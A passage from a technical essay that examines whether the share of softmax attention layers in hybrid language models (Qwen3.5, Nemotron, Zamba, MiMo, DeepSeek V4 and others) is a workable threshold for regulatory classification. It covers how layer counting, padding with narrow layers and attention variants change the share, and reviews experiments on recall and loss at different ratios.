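A cutoff of 22 or 23 per cent would at least keep the three 3:1 models together. It falls in the gap between Nemotron 3 Nano at 20.7 per cent and GLM at 24.4. But a future model could fall in that gap too, since a design with two attention layers in every nine would have a share of 22.2 per cent.

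Cutoffs can also divide a single product line. NVIDIA states in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that the model uses the same hybrid architecture as Nemotron 3 Super, at a larger size. A cutoff of 18 per cent would still separate them, because the share is 20.0 per cent in Ultra and 16.7 per cent in Super. In the Ling 3.0 line, the 124-billion-parameter model of August has five fixed-state layers for each attention layer and the 560-billion-parameter model of October has seven, so the share fell from 16.7 to 12.5 per cent within ten weeks. In Qwen3.5, by contrast, the share is 25 per cent in both the 0.8-billion-parameter model and the 397-billion-parameter one, because both stacks consist of complete groups of four layers.

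The measure is much better at separating hybrids from transformers. GLM's June 2026 release used softmax attention in all 78 of its layers, while the August release used it in 11 of 45. Any cutoff between 25 and 100 per cent would separate the two, and a disagreement over one or two layers would not change the result. Few models have shares in that range. One in Raschka's gallery is a 1.2-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI, with 6 attention layers and 10 short convolutions, which mix only neighbouring tokens, for a share of 37.5 per cent. A cutoff of 50 per cent would be hard to cross by accident, but every hybrid in the table would fall below it, so it would show only whether a model is a hybrid and would not distinguish a model with attention in a quarter of its layers from one with attention in an eighth.

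The share also depends on whether the count includes multi-token prediction (MTP) modules, which many recent models use to draft several tokens ahead and speed up generation. Nemotron 3 Ultra has two MTP heads that share the same parameters, each with an attention layer and an expert layer. Without these heads, attention layers make up 12 of the model's 60 mixing layers (20 per cent). The share rises to 13 of 61 (21.3 per cent) if the shared attention layer counts once, and 14 of 62 (22.6 per cent) if it counts twice.

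Counting the multi-token prediction (MTP) layer could change whether the GLM model passes a 25 per cent cutoff. Raschka lists one MTP layer in addition to the 45 layers of the main stack but does not give its type. If it uses softmax attention, the share rises from 24.4 per cent (11 of 45) to 26.1 per cent (12 of 46). If it is a fixed-state layer, the share drops to 23.9 per cent (11 of 46).

A classification rule should not count multi-token prediction (MTP) modules, because developers can remove them without touching the main stack. Nous Research, for example, released its fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B without an MTP head. If the rule counted these heads, removing one could change a model's class even though the main stack kept all its layers.

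### Changing the share by adding layers

A developer can also move a model across a cutoff on purpose by adding fixed-state layers. If *a* of a model's *T* mixing layers use attention, the share *a*/*T* is below a cutoff *c*, written as a fraction, exactly when *T* is greater than *a*/*c*. Qwen3.5 has 15 attention layers out of 60 mixing layers, a share of exactly 25 per cent. One extra fixed-state layer lowers the share to 15/61, or 24.6 per cent. To fall below 20 per cent, the model needs more than 15/0.20 = 75 mixing layers, so sixteen extra fixed-state layers would bring the share to 15/76, or 19.7 per cent.

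For five of the models, the next table gives how many fixed-state layers would bring the share of attention layers below each cutoff, with the resulting share in brackets.

| Model | Present share | Extra layers to fall below 25% | Extra layers to fall below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 25.8% | 4 (24.7%) | 28 (19.8%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.0% | 1 (24.6%) | 16 (19.7%) |
| GLM | 24.4% | Already below | 11 (19.6%) |
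| Nemotron 3 Nano | 20.7% | Already below | 2 (19.4%) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20.0% | Already below | 1 (19.7%) |

The further a model is above the cutoff, the more it has to grow to get below it. Going from 25 to 20 per cent takes a quarter more mixing layers in a model of any size. If each of Qwen3.5's sixteen extra layers came with its own set of experts, the model would grow from 397 billion to about 500 billion parameters, a large increase just to get around a rule. But a mixing layer does not need its own experts. In Nemotron 3 Super, a Mamba-2 layer and an attention layer can share one expert layer, and a developer could add fixed-state layers to another model in the same way.

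A developer would want a lower share under a rule that restricted attention-heavy models because they were more capable, and a higher share under one that sent models with little attention to a fresh safety review. If a model has T layers, a of which use attention, adding k attention layers raises the share to (a + k)/(T + k). This reaches a cutoff of c when k is at least (cT − a)/(1 − c).

To reach a 25 per cent cutoff, GLM would need one more attention layer, making 12 of 46, or 26.1 per cent. Removing one fixed-state layer would also be enough, since 11 of 44 is exactly 25 per cent. Nemotron 3 Ultra would need four more attention layers, making 16 of 64. Ling 2.5 starts much lower and would need fourteen more. Replacing ten of its fixed-state layers with attention would also be enough, and would keep the total at 80.

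### Very narrow layers

All these calculations count layers equally, but an added layer can be far smaller than the others. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, an attention layer has 64 query heads with 128 entries each, which gives it a width of 64 × 128 = 8,192. The vectors that pass between layers also have 8,192 entries, so the query and output matrices hold 8,192 × 8,192 numbers each. The key and value matrices are smaller because there are only two key-value heads. Together, the four matrices contain about 138 million parameters.

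An attention layer with one query head and one key-value head would need four matrices of 8,192 × 128 numbers, or 4.2 million parameters. It would count as a full layer, though it would be one thirty-third the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's existing attention layers. Adding four of these narrow layers would raise the model's share from 20 to 25 per cent. The model uses 55 billion parameters for each token, and the new layers would add 17 million, an increase of 0.03 per cent.

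The same method can also lower the share. Each of the model's Mamba-2 layers has 256 heads, but adding a Mamba-2 layer with only one head would reduce the share to 19.7 per cent, just as adding a full-sized one would.

The share can rise even if the added attention layers do nothing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* describes a skip connection around every layer, which adds the layer's output to its input vector. If a layer's output matrix contains only zeros, the vector passes through unchanged. A developer could insert four such attention layers into a finished model without any training. The model would give exactly the same answers as before, but its share would rise from 20 to 25 per cent.

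An inspector with access to the parameters could easily find a layer of zeros. A narrow layer trained with the rest of the model is harder to dismiss, because it makes some contribution. Uneven width is also not suspicious in itself, since several transformers in Raschka's gallery vary in width between layers for ordinary design reasons. Poolside set the number of query heads separately for each layer of its Laguna models, and Domyn Edge, a model with 3.9 billion parameters, uses heads of 64 entries in its sliding-window layers and 256 in its full-attention layers.

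Weighting each layer by its width would make the narrow additions almost worthless. For a Mamba-2 layer, width is again the number of heads multiplied by the entries per head. In Nemotron 3 Nano, this is 64 × 64 = 4,096, and the attention layers have the same width at 32 × 128. The weighted share is therefore still 20.7 per cent. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the Mamba-2 layers are twice as wide as the attention layers, at 16,384 compared with 8,192. Its weighted share is

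12 × 8,192 / (12 × 8,192 + 48 × 16,384) = 11.1 per cent

Four attention layers with one head each would raise this only to 11.2 per cent.

Nano and Ultra have almost the same share of attention layers when each layer counts once, but attention's share of the total width is about half as large in Ultra as in Nano. Layers of equal width can still differ in computation, because only the attention layer's computation per token grows with the context.

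## Layers that are hard to classify

Weighting layers by width does not help if people disagree about which layers count as softmax attention. Some designs reuse one attention block at many points in the stack, and some run attention beside a fixed-state layer. Others restrict which tokens attention covers, or replace the softmax with a similar function. Depending on how these layers are counted, the same model can have an attention share of 100 per cent or close to zero.

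### One attention block used many times

*Zamba* (Glorioso, Anthony et al., 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that consists of Mamba layers and a single attention block, which is used 13 times, once after every six Mamba layers. The block contains softmax attention and a feed-forward network, and its weights are the same at every use. Its input combines a token's current vector with the vector the token had before the first layer. A matrix that differs from use to use then converts the output for the next Mamba layer. Reusing the block adds computation without adding many parameters.

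Zamba's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 76 layers. The model uses its shared attention layer once per six Mamba layers, so 13 uses are consistent with that count only if all 76 are Mamba layers. The paper's appendix gives 80 layers, which would lower each of Zamba's shares in the table below by less than one percentage point.

Attention layers are harder to count in the successors, the Zamba2 models. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes three models. The two larger ones alternate between two shared blocks. The smallest has one shared block, but each use adds its own low-rank adapter to the attention, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger matrix, so the weights are nearly but not exactly the same each time. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) counts 37 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers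 in the smallest model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, EchoLabs33's *Zamba2 7B Instruct v2 GGUF*, a third-party conversion, lists 81 layers, 13 of them with attention.

| Model | Each set of attention weights counts once | Each use counts | Layers that contain attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba, 7 billion | 1 of 77 (1.3%) | 13 of 89 (14.6%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| Zamba2, 1.2 billion | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 6 of 43 (14.0%) | 6 of 37 (16.2%) |
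| Zamba2, 7 billion | 2 of 83 (2.4%) | 13 of 94 (13.8%) | 13 of 81 (16.0%) |

The last column counts each use of the block, together with the Mamba layer beside it, as one layer. The last two columns both count every use of the block, but switching between them would change the class of all three models under a 15 per cent cutoff.

A good reason to count every use is that the block receives a different input each time, so it computes new keys and values that the software must store separately. *GoldFinch* (2024), which introduces another hybrid, notes that Zamba's attention blocks share parameters but cannot share a KV cache. The same point about Zamba2 appears in a code comment in vLLM, a program for running language models. Counting sets of weights instead would also require a rule for how different two sets must be to count separately, since developers can make an adapter any size.

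### Attention and fixed-state parts in one layer

Every layer of Falcon-H1 contains both attention and Mamba-2, so the model's attention share depends on what is counted. Counting layers that contain attention gives 100 per cent, and counting the attention and Mamba-2 parts separately gives 50 per cent. Counting heads gives roughly 33 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version, which has about one attention head for every two Mamba-2 heads, according to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

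Counting the parts separately makes sense because researchers can remove either one and leave the other running. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) did this for each part in each of the 36 layers of the smallest Falcon-H1.

*Hymba* (2024) introduced a similar design, in which attention heads and Mamba heads receive the same input and the layer combines their outputs. Sources disagree on the number of heads. Wang, Tse and Zhu treat the Mamba part as a single head and count 25 attention heads and 1 Mamba head in each of the 32 layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so attention makes up 96 per cent of the heads. The survey reports at most about a fifth as many attention heads as Mamba heads, which puts attention's share at no more than about 17 per cent. Width is a better basis for a rule than the number of heads, because it stays the same however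 the layer is divided into heads.

Neither the number of heads nor the width shows which part of a layer matters more. In *Hymba*'s experiments, removing one attention head lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a text, by 0.24 per cent on average. Removing one Mamba head lowered it by 1.1 per cent, and without the first layer's Mamba head the model did no better than guessing.

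In a different test, Wang and colleagues recorded the average output of each head on prompts that contained ten worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then added the averages for the most influential heads to prompts without any examples. In both Hymba and Zamba2, this improved the answers considerably when the averages came from attention heads, but only slightly when they came from Mamba heads. Bosco and Srinivasan, by contrast, found that the refusal signal in Zamba2 acted mainly through the Mamba layers.

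In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the attention mechanism for each head separately. They look in a trained transformer for the heads that matter most for retrieval. To test a head, they replace its output on one prompt with its output on a slightly altered prompt, and measure how much less the model favours the correct answer. The most important heads keep full attention and the others become Gated DeltaNet heads, with up to seven of these for each full-attention head.

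At that ratio, 12.5 per cent of the heads use full attention, but the share of layers that contain full attention depends on where those heads are. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 16 heads each, and 64 of its 512 heads use full attention. Those heads could be in every layer, with two in each, or they could fill just four layers, which is 12.5 per cent of the total. Tan and colleagues found that the heads important for retrieval were mostly in the deeper layers, so there is little reason to expect an even spread.

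In some designs, the share of full attention varies with the input. The survey describes models that assign heads to full attention or a more efficient mechanism according to the current input, and Tan and colleagues describe others that make this choice for each token. A configuration file cannot give the attention share of such a model. A classification rule would have to specify test texts and use the average or lowest share measured on them.

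### Attention with a window

MiMo-V2.5, a transformer from Xiaomi, has 48 mixing layers, all with softmax attention. According to Raschka's gallery, 39 use sliding-window attention and 9 use full (global) attention. Each window covers the latest 128 tokens, so a windowed layer's memory stops growing once the window is full.

Information can travel further than one window because each layer passes it on to the next. A windowed layer moves it by at most 127 positions, so 39 of them can move it by at most 39 × 127 = 4,953. The model accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, and information more than 4,953 positions away has to pass through at least one of the nine global layers.

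MiMo-V2.5 uses softmax attention in all 48 of its mixing layers but full attention in only 9 (18.75 per cent). The hybrid Qwen3.5 uses full attention in 25 per cent of its layers and no other softmax attention, so both of its shares are 25 per cent. A rule that required full attention in at least a fifth of mixing layers would accept Qwen3.5 and reject MiMo-V2.5, although only Qwen3.5 contains fixed-state layers. A rule that required softmax attention in at least half of them would accept MiMo-V2.5 and reject Qwen3.5.

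The two readings also give different results for hybrids. *GoldFinch* describes Samba, which repeats a Mamba layer, a feed-forward layer, a windowed attention layer and another feed-forward layer. Half of Samba's mixing layers use softmax attention, twice the proportion in Qwen3.5, but none of these attention layers can look up a token outside its window.

If only full attention counts, layers with long windows are hard to classify, because they do exactly what full attention does on any text that fits in the window. MiMo-V2.5's window covers 128 tokens, while a 535-billion-parameter model from Marin uses 2,048, so on a text of 1,000 tokens only Marin's windowed layers match full attention. A strict definition would also exclude a layer whose window is one token shorter than the longest permitted context, although it behaves almost the same as full attention. A rule would need to set a minimum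 window length, either in tokens or as a fraction of the context.

### Attention to selected tokens

A variant of MiMo-V2.5 from September 2026 keeps the 39 windowed layers and replaces the nine global ones with sparse attention. For each query, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the layer computes its softmax over the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. For texts of up to 2,048 tokens, this gives the same result as full attention. At the maximum context, the layer attends to only 0.2 per cent of the tokens.

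The variant has no full attention, so its share on that reading falls from 18.75 per cent to zero. But it can still attend to any earlier token. As Tan and colleagues point out, sparse attention selects different tokens for different queries, so the model has to keep the keys and values of every token. If the indexer misses an important token for one query, the layer can still select it for a later one.

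The next table gives three shares for several models, using the layer counts in Raschka's gallery and, for Samba, the pattern described above. The middle column includes full and sparse attention layers but not windowed ones.

| Model | Softmax attention of any kind | Can read any earlier token | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GLM, 320 billion | 24.4% | 24.4% | 0% |
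| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| MiMo-V2.5, sparse variant | 100% | 18.75% | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Successor to MiniMax M3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Samba | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

With a cutoff of 20 per cent, all seven models pass on the first measure, four on the second and only Qwen3.5 on the third. The third measure exaggerates some differences. MiniMax M3 has three full-attention layers and 57 sparse ones, while its successor has 60 sparse layers and the same 428 billion parameters. The successor's full attention share is zero, as is that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developers converted all 24 of Kimi K3's full-attention layers to sparse attention.

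Some sparse layers reuse the tokens selected for another layer. In GLM's June 2026 release, the indexer selects tokens for one layer, and the next three use the same selection. All 78 mixing layers have their own attention weights, but only about 20 have their own token selection. Counting selections instead of layers would reduce the model's softmax attention share to roughly a quarter.

### Attention to merged tokens

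DeepSeek V4, previewed in April 2026, saves memory by merging several neighbouring tokens into one entry, whereas multi-head latent attention keeps one entry per token. The softmax then gives weights to the merged entries. V4's compressed sparse attention (CSA) selects some of the entries for each query, while its heavily compressed attention (HCA) merges many more tokens into each entry and reads every entry.

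For example, a context of 1,048,576 tokens would produce 262,144 entries if each entry covered 4 tokens, or 8,192 if each covered 128. The memory still grows with the text, though more slowly, so neither mechanism is a fixed-state layer.

The smaller V4 model has 43 mixing layers: 2 with only a sliding window, 21 with CSA and 20 with HCA. All of them use softmax, so the softmax share is 100 per cent. If full attention means attention to the whole preceding context without a window or selection, the 20 HCA layers qualify and the full-attention share is 46.5 per cent. If it also requires a separate entry for every token, no layer qualifies.

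The first definition gives an odd result for Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which has 37 HCA layers and 6 sparse layers that use multi-head latent attention. The definition counts the HCA layers, 86 per cent of the total, although they can read distant tokens only in merged groups. It excludes the sparse layers, the other 14 per cent, although they can pick out a single distant token. A definition for a rule about looking up earlier text should therefore require a separate entry for each token and allow layers that select among those entries.

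### Attention without a softmax

Sigmoid attention keeps the queries, keys, values and cache of ordinary attention but computes the weights differently. The weight for token j becomes

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−qᵢ·kⱼ / √d))

Each sigmoid weight lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the other tokens' scores. In the three-token example from the introduction to softmax attention, the scores after division by √2 were 1.414, 0 and 0.707. The sigmoid weights for these scores are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.67, while the softmax weights are 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28. The sigmoid weights add up to 1.97 instead of 1, so the output is a weighted sum, not an average. The total could become very large on long texts, but designers can prevent this by subtracting a constant from every score.

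In sigmoid attention, the sigmoid depends on the query and the key jointly, as the exponential in softmax does, so the layer has to keep every key. If a developer replaced the softmax with a sigmoid in every layer of a transformer, its softmax attention share would drop from 100 per cent to zero, but it could still attend to the same tokens and its memory would grow at the same rate. A sigmoid output gate, which the gallery lists for Instella-MoE and several other models, is different because it scales the output of an attention layer after the softmax.

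Differential attention, a milder departure from softmax attention, computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other, so some of the resulting weights can be negative. Olala v1.0 Mini has 7 such layers and 29 Mamba-3 layers. Its attention share is 19.4 per cent if a layer counts when any part of its calculation uses a softmax, and zero if the final weights must come directly from a softmax.

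Linear attention can also come close to softmax attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple feature map, but other maps can produce similarities that resemble the exponential. One such map turns a vector (a, b) into (exp a, exp b, exp −a, exp −b). With this map, the similarities between the query and the three keys in the same example are 22.14, 6.17 and 9.52. The table compares the resulting weights with those of softmax and of the simple map.

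| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.86, 0.42) |
| Linear attention, exponential map | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.25 | (0.84, 0.41) |
| Linear attention, simple map | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.31 | (0.75, 0.56) |

The exponential map gets much closer to softmax, but the layer still stores only a matrix of eight numbers and a vector of four, no matter how long the text is. Developers can improve the match by training the map to reproduce the attention weights of an existing transformer. Tan and colleagues' HedgeMamba method first trains a linear layer this way, then uses it as the starting point for a Mamba layer. They cite earlier findings that simple conversions of this kind often lose accuracy on tasks that depend on recall.

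A layer that imitates softmax should count as a fixed-state layer under any rule concerned with recall. If the rule were based on whether a layer's attention weights resembled softmax weights, a model made entirely of such layers could be classified as 100 per cent softmax attention. A test on short texts could easily miss the difference because the state is not yet full. Searching the code for a softmax would not reliably identify softmax attention either, since a feature map can apply a softmax to the entries of a single vector without comparing any tokens.

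### Layers that run more than once

A looped model runs some of its layers repeatedly with the same weights. GLM-5.4 (November 2026) has 78 distinct layers. The first 26 run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so each token goes through 26 + 56 + 24 = 106 layer applications. Every application uses softmax attention, so the softmax share is 100 per cent whether one counts distinct layers or layer applications. The full attention share is zero by either count because all the long-range attention is sparse.

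The second pass is harder to classify in GLM-5.4 than in Zamba. Zamba's block makes and stores new keys and values for all tokens at each use. When a middle layer of GLM-5.4 runs for the second time, it reads the distant tokens selected in its first pass and a new window of 128 recent tokens, without searching the whole context again. If a rule counted only applications that make their own long-range selection, attention would make up 78 of 106 applications, or 73.6 per cent.

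Looping leaves the share of full attention unchanged if the repeated part has the same mix of layers as the whole model. NVIDIA's looped 4-billion-parameter model runs its middle 20 layers twice, between two groups of 8. Every fourth layer has full attention and the rest have a window, so full attention makes up 9 of 36 distinct layers and 14 of 56 applications, which is 25 per cent in both cases. But running each of Qwen3.5's 15 attention layers twice, without repeating the others, would raise the share of applications from 15 of 60 to 30 of 75, or 40 per cent, without changing the number of distinct layers.

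Raschka gives NVIDIA's 56 applications as the default, which implies that users could choose a different number of passes. The count of applications would then depend on that choice, so a rule would have to specify which setting to use.

Layers can also have separate weights but shared memory, the reverse of Zamba. One 552-billion-parameter model in the gallery, from September 2026, has 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers. The decoder layers have separate weights, but for long-range attention they all take their keys and values from the final encoder states.

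### Which properties a rule would have to name

The term "softmax attention layer" implies four properties that usually occur together in a transformer. The layer weights tokens with a softmax, can attend to any earlier token, has a memory that grows with the text, and has its own parameters. The designs above have some of these properties without the others.

| Layer | Softmax weights | Reach | Growing memory | Own weights |
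|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | Every earlier token | Yes | Yes |
| Zamba's shared block | Yes | Every earlier token | Yes, at each use | No |
| Sliding-window attention | Yes | Recent tokens | No, once the window is full | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Yes | Any earlier token, if selected | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed attention in DeepSeek V4 | Yes | Distant tokens in merged groups | Yes, more slowly | Yes |
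| Sigmoid attention | No | Every earlier token | Yes | Yes |
| Linear attention that imitates softmax | Approximately | Only through a summary | No | Yes |
| Second pass in GLM-5.4 | Yes | Tokens from the first selection and a recent window | No further long-range growth | No |

The word "softmax" is the least useful part of the definition, because requiring it would exclude sigmoid attention, which stores and retrieves tokens in the same way. For a rule meant to keep models familiar, it matters more that a layer keeps separate entries for tokens and gives each its own weight. Tools that read attention weights depend on this property, which sliding-window and sparse attention have but fixed-state layers lack.

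The rule needs a separate requirement for reach, because a windowed layer can meet the first requirement even though it can't retrieve anything from far back. If the rule aimed to limit efficiency gains, whether a layer's memory grows with the context would matter more than either requirement. Whether a layer has its own weights affects only how many times to count it. If we counted each use that stores new entries for the whole context, we would include all 13 uses of Zamba's block and exclude the second pass in GLM-5.4.

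To judge how familiar a model's architecture is, a regulator could require two shares: the share of attention that gives individual tokens their own weights, and the share of such attention that can reach any earlier token. Both would be weighted by width where a layer combines attention with something else. If all layers within each model were equally wide, the shares would be 100 and about 19 per cent for MiMo-V2.5, and 25 and 25 per cent for Qwen3.5. With a single cutoff, the regulator would have to treat one of these models as more familiar, although MiMo-V2.5 uses layers closer to those of a standard transformer and Qwen3.5 has the larger share of layers that can search the whole text.

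## What the number of attention layers predicts

A cutoff on the share of attention layers is easier to justify if models above and below it behave differently. Researchers can test this by training models that differ only in that share. The main experiments of this kind use models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than most production hybrids. They show a large change between models with no full attention and models with a little. Above that level, most results change gradually or hardly at all, and other design choices often have larger effects.

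### Recall at different ratios

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models that combine full attention with six kinds of fixed-state layer. Half have 340 million parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens, and half have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion. The hybrids have 24, 12, 6 or 3 fixed-state layers for each attention layer. Other models have no attention, and a transformer serves as the baseline.

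The paper's measure of language modelling is average accuracy on six short-text tests, such as science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. Its measure of recall is RULER, a set of tests that mostly require a model to find or trace items in a longer text. The 340-million-parameter models recalled too little for a useful comparison. In the table, GLA and HGRN-2 are fixed-state layers in which parts of the state fade at rates that depend on the input.

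| Fixed-state layers per attention layer | Attention share | Short-text accuracy, average | Recall, average | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | GLA | HGRN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0% | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.203 |
| 24 | 4.0% | 0.476 | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.341 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 12 | 7.7% | 0.478 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.288 | 0.368 |
| 6 | 14.3% | 0.480 | 0.390 | 0.371 | 0.425 | 0.330 | 0.434 |
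| 3 | 25.0% | 0.479 | 0.397 | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.332 | 0.395 |

Accuracy on short texts barely changes with the proportion of attention layers. Average recall rises most between no attention layers and one in 25, and rises again between one in 13 and one in seven. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six fixed-state layers per attention layer, which means that 14.3 to 25 per cent of the layers use attention. At those ratios, the best hybrids matched or exceeded the transformer's recall score of 0.423.

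The evidence for a cutoff in that range is weaker than the recommendation suggests. The paper states that recall nearly doubles between ratios of 24:1 and 3:1, but the averages in its own table rise only from 0.338 to 0.397, or about 17 per cent. Results for individual layer types are also uneven. DeltaNet's score fell by 0.065 when its attention share rose from 4 to 7.7 per cent, more than the average gain between 4 and 25 per cent. HGRN-2 did better with one attention layer in seven than with one in four. Since no model had a share between 25 and 100 per cent, the experiment cannot show where recall stops improving.

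The choice of fixed-state layer mattered at least as much as the ratio. The GLA hybrid with one attention layer in seven scored 0.330, lower than Gated DeltaNet with no attention. Hybrids built on RetNet, whose state fades at a constant rate, had almost no recall at any ratio. A rule that accepted every model with 25 per cent attention layers would therefore accept some that recall very little.

Models with similar average scores can also differ in how well they handle particular long-text tasks. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 25 per cent softmax attention layers scored 0.440 on RULER overall, close to the transformer's score. But it scored higher than the transformer on finding a single value (0.875 compared with 0.559) and lower on answering questions (0.300 compared with 0.412).

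### Loss at different ratios

Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) also tested higher shares of attention layers in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, a study led from Meta. They combined full attention with Mamba-2 and trained every model on 60 billion tokens. Their main measure is loss, the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.01 means the model with the lower loss gave the correct tokens about 1 per cent more probability on average. The table gives the results for models with about one billion parameters.

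| Attention layers | Mamba-2 layers | Attention share | Loss | Accuracy on short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0% | 2.758 | 52.3% |
| 1 | 12 | 7.7% | 2.741 | 53.1% |
| 2 | 11 | 15.4% | 2.735 | 53.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 23.1% | 2.733 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 7 | 50.0% | 2.725 | 54.0% |
| 16 | 0 | 100% | 2.750 | 52.0% |

All four hybrids had a lower loss than either unmixed model. The first attention layer lowered the loss by 0.017, about as much as the next six together. Replacing the remaining Mamba-2 layers with attention then raised it by 0.025. The models with 350 million parameters followed the same pattern. If any proportion of attention layers marks a change in general quality, it lies at one end of the scale, either between no attention and some or between some and all.

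The first of these changes is clearer on tasks that depend on retrieving details. Bae and colleagues trained five one-billion-parameter models with equal computation and fine-tuned each for particular tasks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the model with only Mamba-2 scored 36.5. The hybrid with two attention layers out of 13 scored 51.7, almost the same as the transformer's 51.9. On summarizing government reports, the three models scored 13.1, 19.6 and 20.6, in the same order. On SQuAD, another question-answering test, all three scored about 55, so even this difference depends on the task.

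A model with more attention layers can have worse recall. Bae and colleagues tested whether models trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens could find a seven-digit number hidden in texts of up to 14,000 tokens. The transformer's accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond the training length because of the way it encodes positions. The hybrid with two attention layers still found the number reliably in texts about one and a half times the training length. The transformer could therefore do worse than the hybrid on a safety test that relies on recall from long texts.

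Bae and colleagues recommend equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers for the best quality, and about one attention layer to five Mamba-2 layers as a compromise between quality and speed. The second ratio reflects the time attention takes to run, not a sudden change in the model's behaviour.

### Differences between models with the same share

Bae and colleagues also moved the attention layers while keeping their number constant. In a model with one attention layer and 12 Mamba-2 layers, quality was best when the attention layer was near the middle and much worse when it was near the start. Hybrids with a higher share of attention layers did worse than the unmixed models when their first layer was attention. In these early layers, attention spread almost evenly over all tokens. Bae and colleagues suspect that this conflicts with Mamba's focus on nearby text, but they did not test that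 explanation.

Combining attention and Mamba-2 inside a layer also changed the results. In this design, two of 13 layers contained a half-sized attention part beside a half-sized Mamba-2 part, so the model had attention in as many layers as the ordinary hybrid, but at about half the width. With the same training computation, it reached a loss of 2.709 and an accuracy of 54.9 per cent, compared with 2.716 and 54.0 per cent for the ordinary hybrid. Neither the number of attention layers nor their width would have reliably predicted which model was better.

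The layers without full attention also influence how fast a model learns to use its full-attention layers. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained six designs in which every second layer used full attention. The other layers used sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or one of three fixed-state mechanisms. All six had almost the same loss on short texts throughout training. Their scores on a measure of long-context prediction differed widely early on but became similar after enough training.

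The design with the longest window was the slowest to learn long-range retrieval. A window of 2,048 tokens contains most of the information that helps to predict the next token, so training puts little pressure on the full-attention layers to search further back. Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". To check it, they tracked the attention heads that eventually did the long-range retrieval. With the longest window, these heads took longer to concentrate on the right token, and their parameters took longer to settle. A model with many attention layers may therefore retrieve poorly halfway through training and well at the end, although its share of attention layers stays the same.

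Changing how the full-attention layers encode position had an even clearer effect. Transformers usually adjust queries and keys to reflect each token's position. Qiao and colleagues removed this adjustment from the full-attention layers of a model with 0.66 billion parameters and windows of 128 tokens. On tests of finding items in texts of 16,000 tokens, the model's score rose from 65.9 to 82.3, while a transformer of the same size scored 67.1. The share of full-attention layers stayed at 50 per cent, and accuracy on short texts did not change.

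Qiao and colleagues also compared this one-in-two design with one that used full attention in only one layer out of four. Short-text loss was almost identical. In the smallest models, long-context prediction was worse with less full attention, but the gap closed as the models grew. This is probably because a small model has too few full-attention layers at that ratio. A quarter of the layers is two or three in their smallest transformer, which has 10 layers, and seven or eight in their largest, which has 30. If a model needs a certain number of full-attention layers, whatever its depth, then a percentage threshold would require more of them than necessary in a deep model and might accept a shallow model with too few.

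### Layer order

An experiment with a few layer orders cannot rule out that a better measure of quantity would predict behaviour. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) approach the problem mathematically in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*. They write T for an attention layer with a limited window and S for a fixed-state layer. A T layer can compute anything from the last W positions. An S layer can compute anything from a state of B bits, which it updates token by token. Each layer can pass P bits per position to the next. Because the layers have this much freedom, the proof does not depend on the details of any particular mechanism.

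The simplest case has two layers. Suppose the input is the list 7, 3, 9, 4, then a request for the third item, then 100 zeros. The model must output 9 at the very end. With attention first (TS), this is easy:

1. The attention layer has a window of five positions. When the request arrives, it sees the request and the whole list, and it outputs 9.
2. The fixed-state layer stores the 9 and keeps it while the zeros pass.
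3. At the end, the fixed-state layer outputs the 9. Its state only has to distinguish eleven cases, which are the ten digits and "no answer yet".

With the fixed-state layer first (ST), the same task needs far more memory:

1. The fixed-state layer reads the list before it reads the request. Since the request could be for any item, the state has to preserve all four digits, which takes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 different states.
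2. After the request, the layer can output the 9, but only because it has stored the whole list.
3. The attention layer cannot reduce this burden. At the end, its window covers only the zeros, so all it learns about the list has to come through the state.

For a list of 1,000 digits, a window of 1,001 positions and a longer run of zeros, the first layer order still needs only eleven states. The second needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which take about 3,322 bits to store. Both models have one attention layer out of two, so any measure based on the share of attention layers would put them in the same class.

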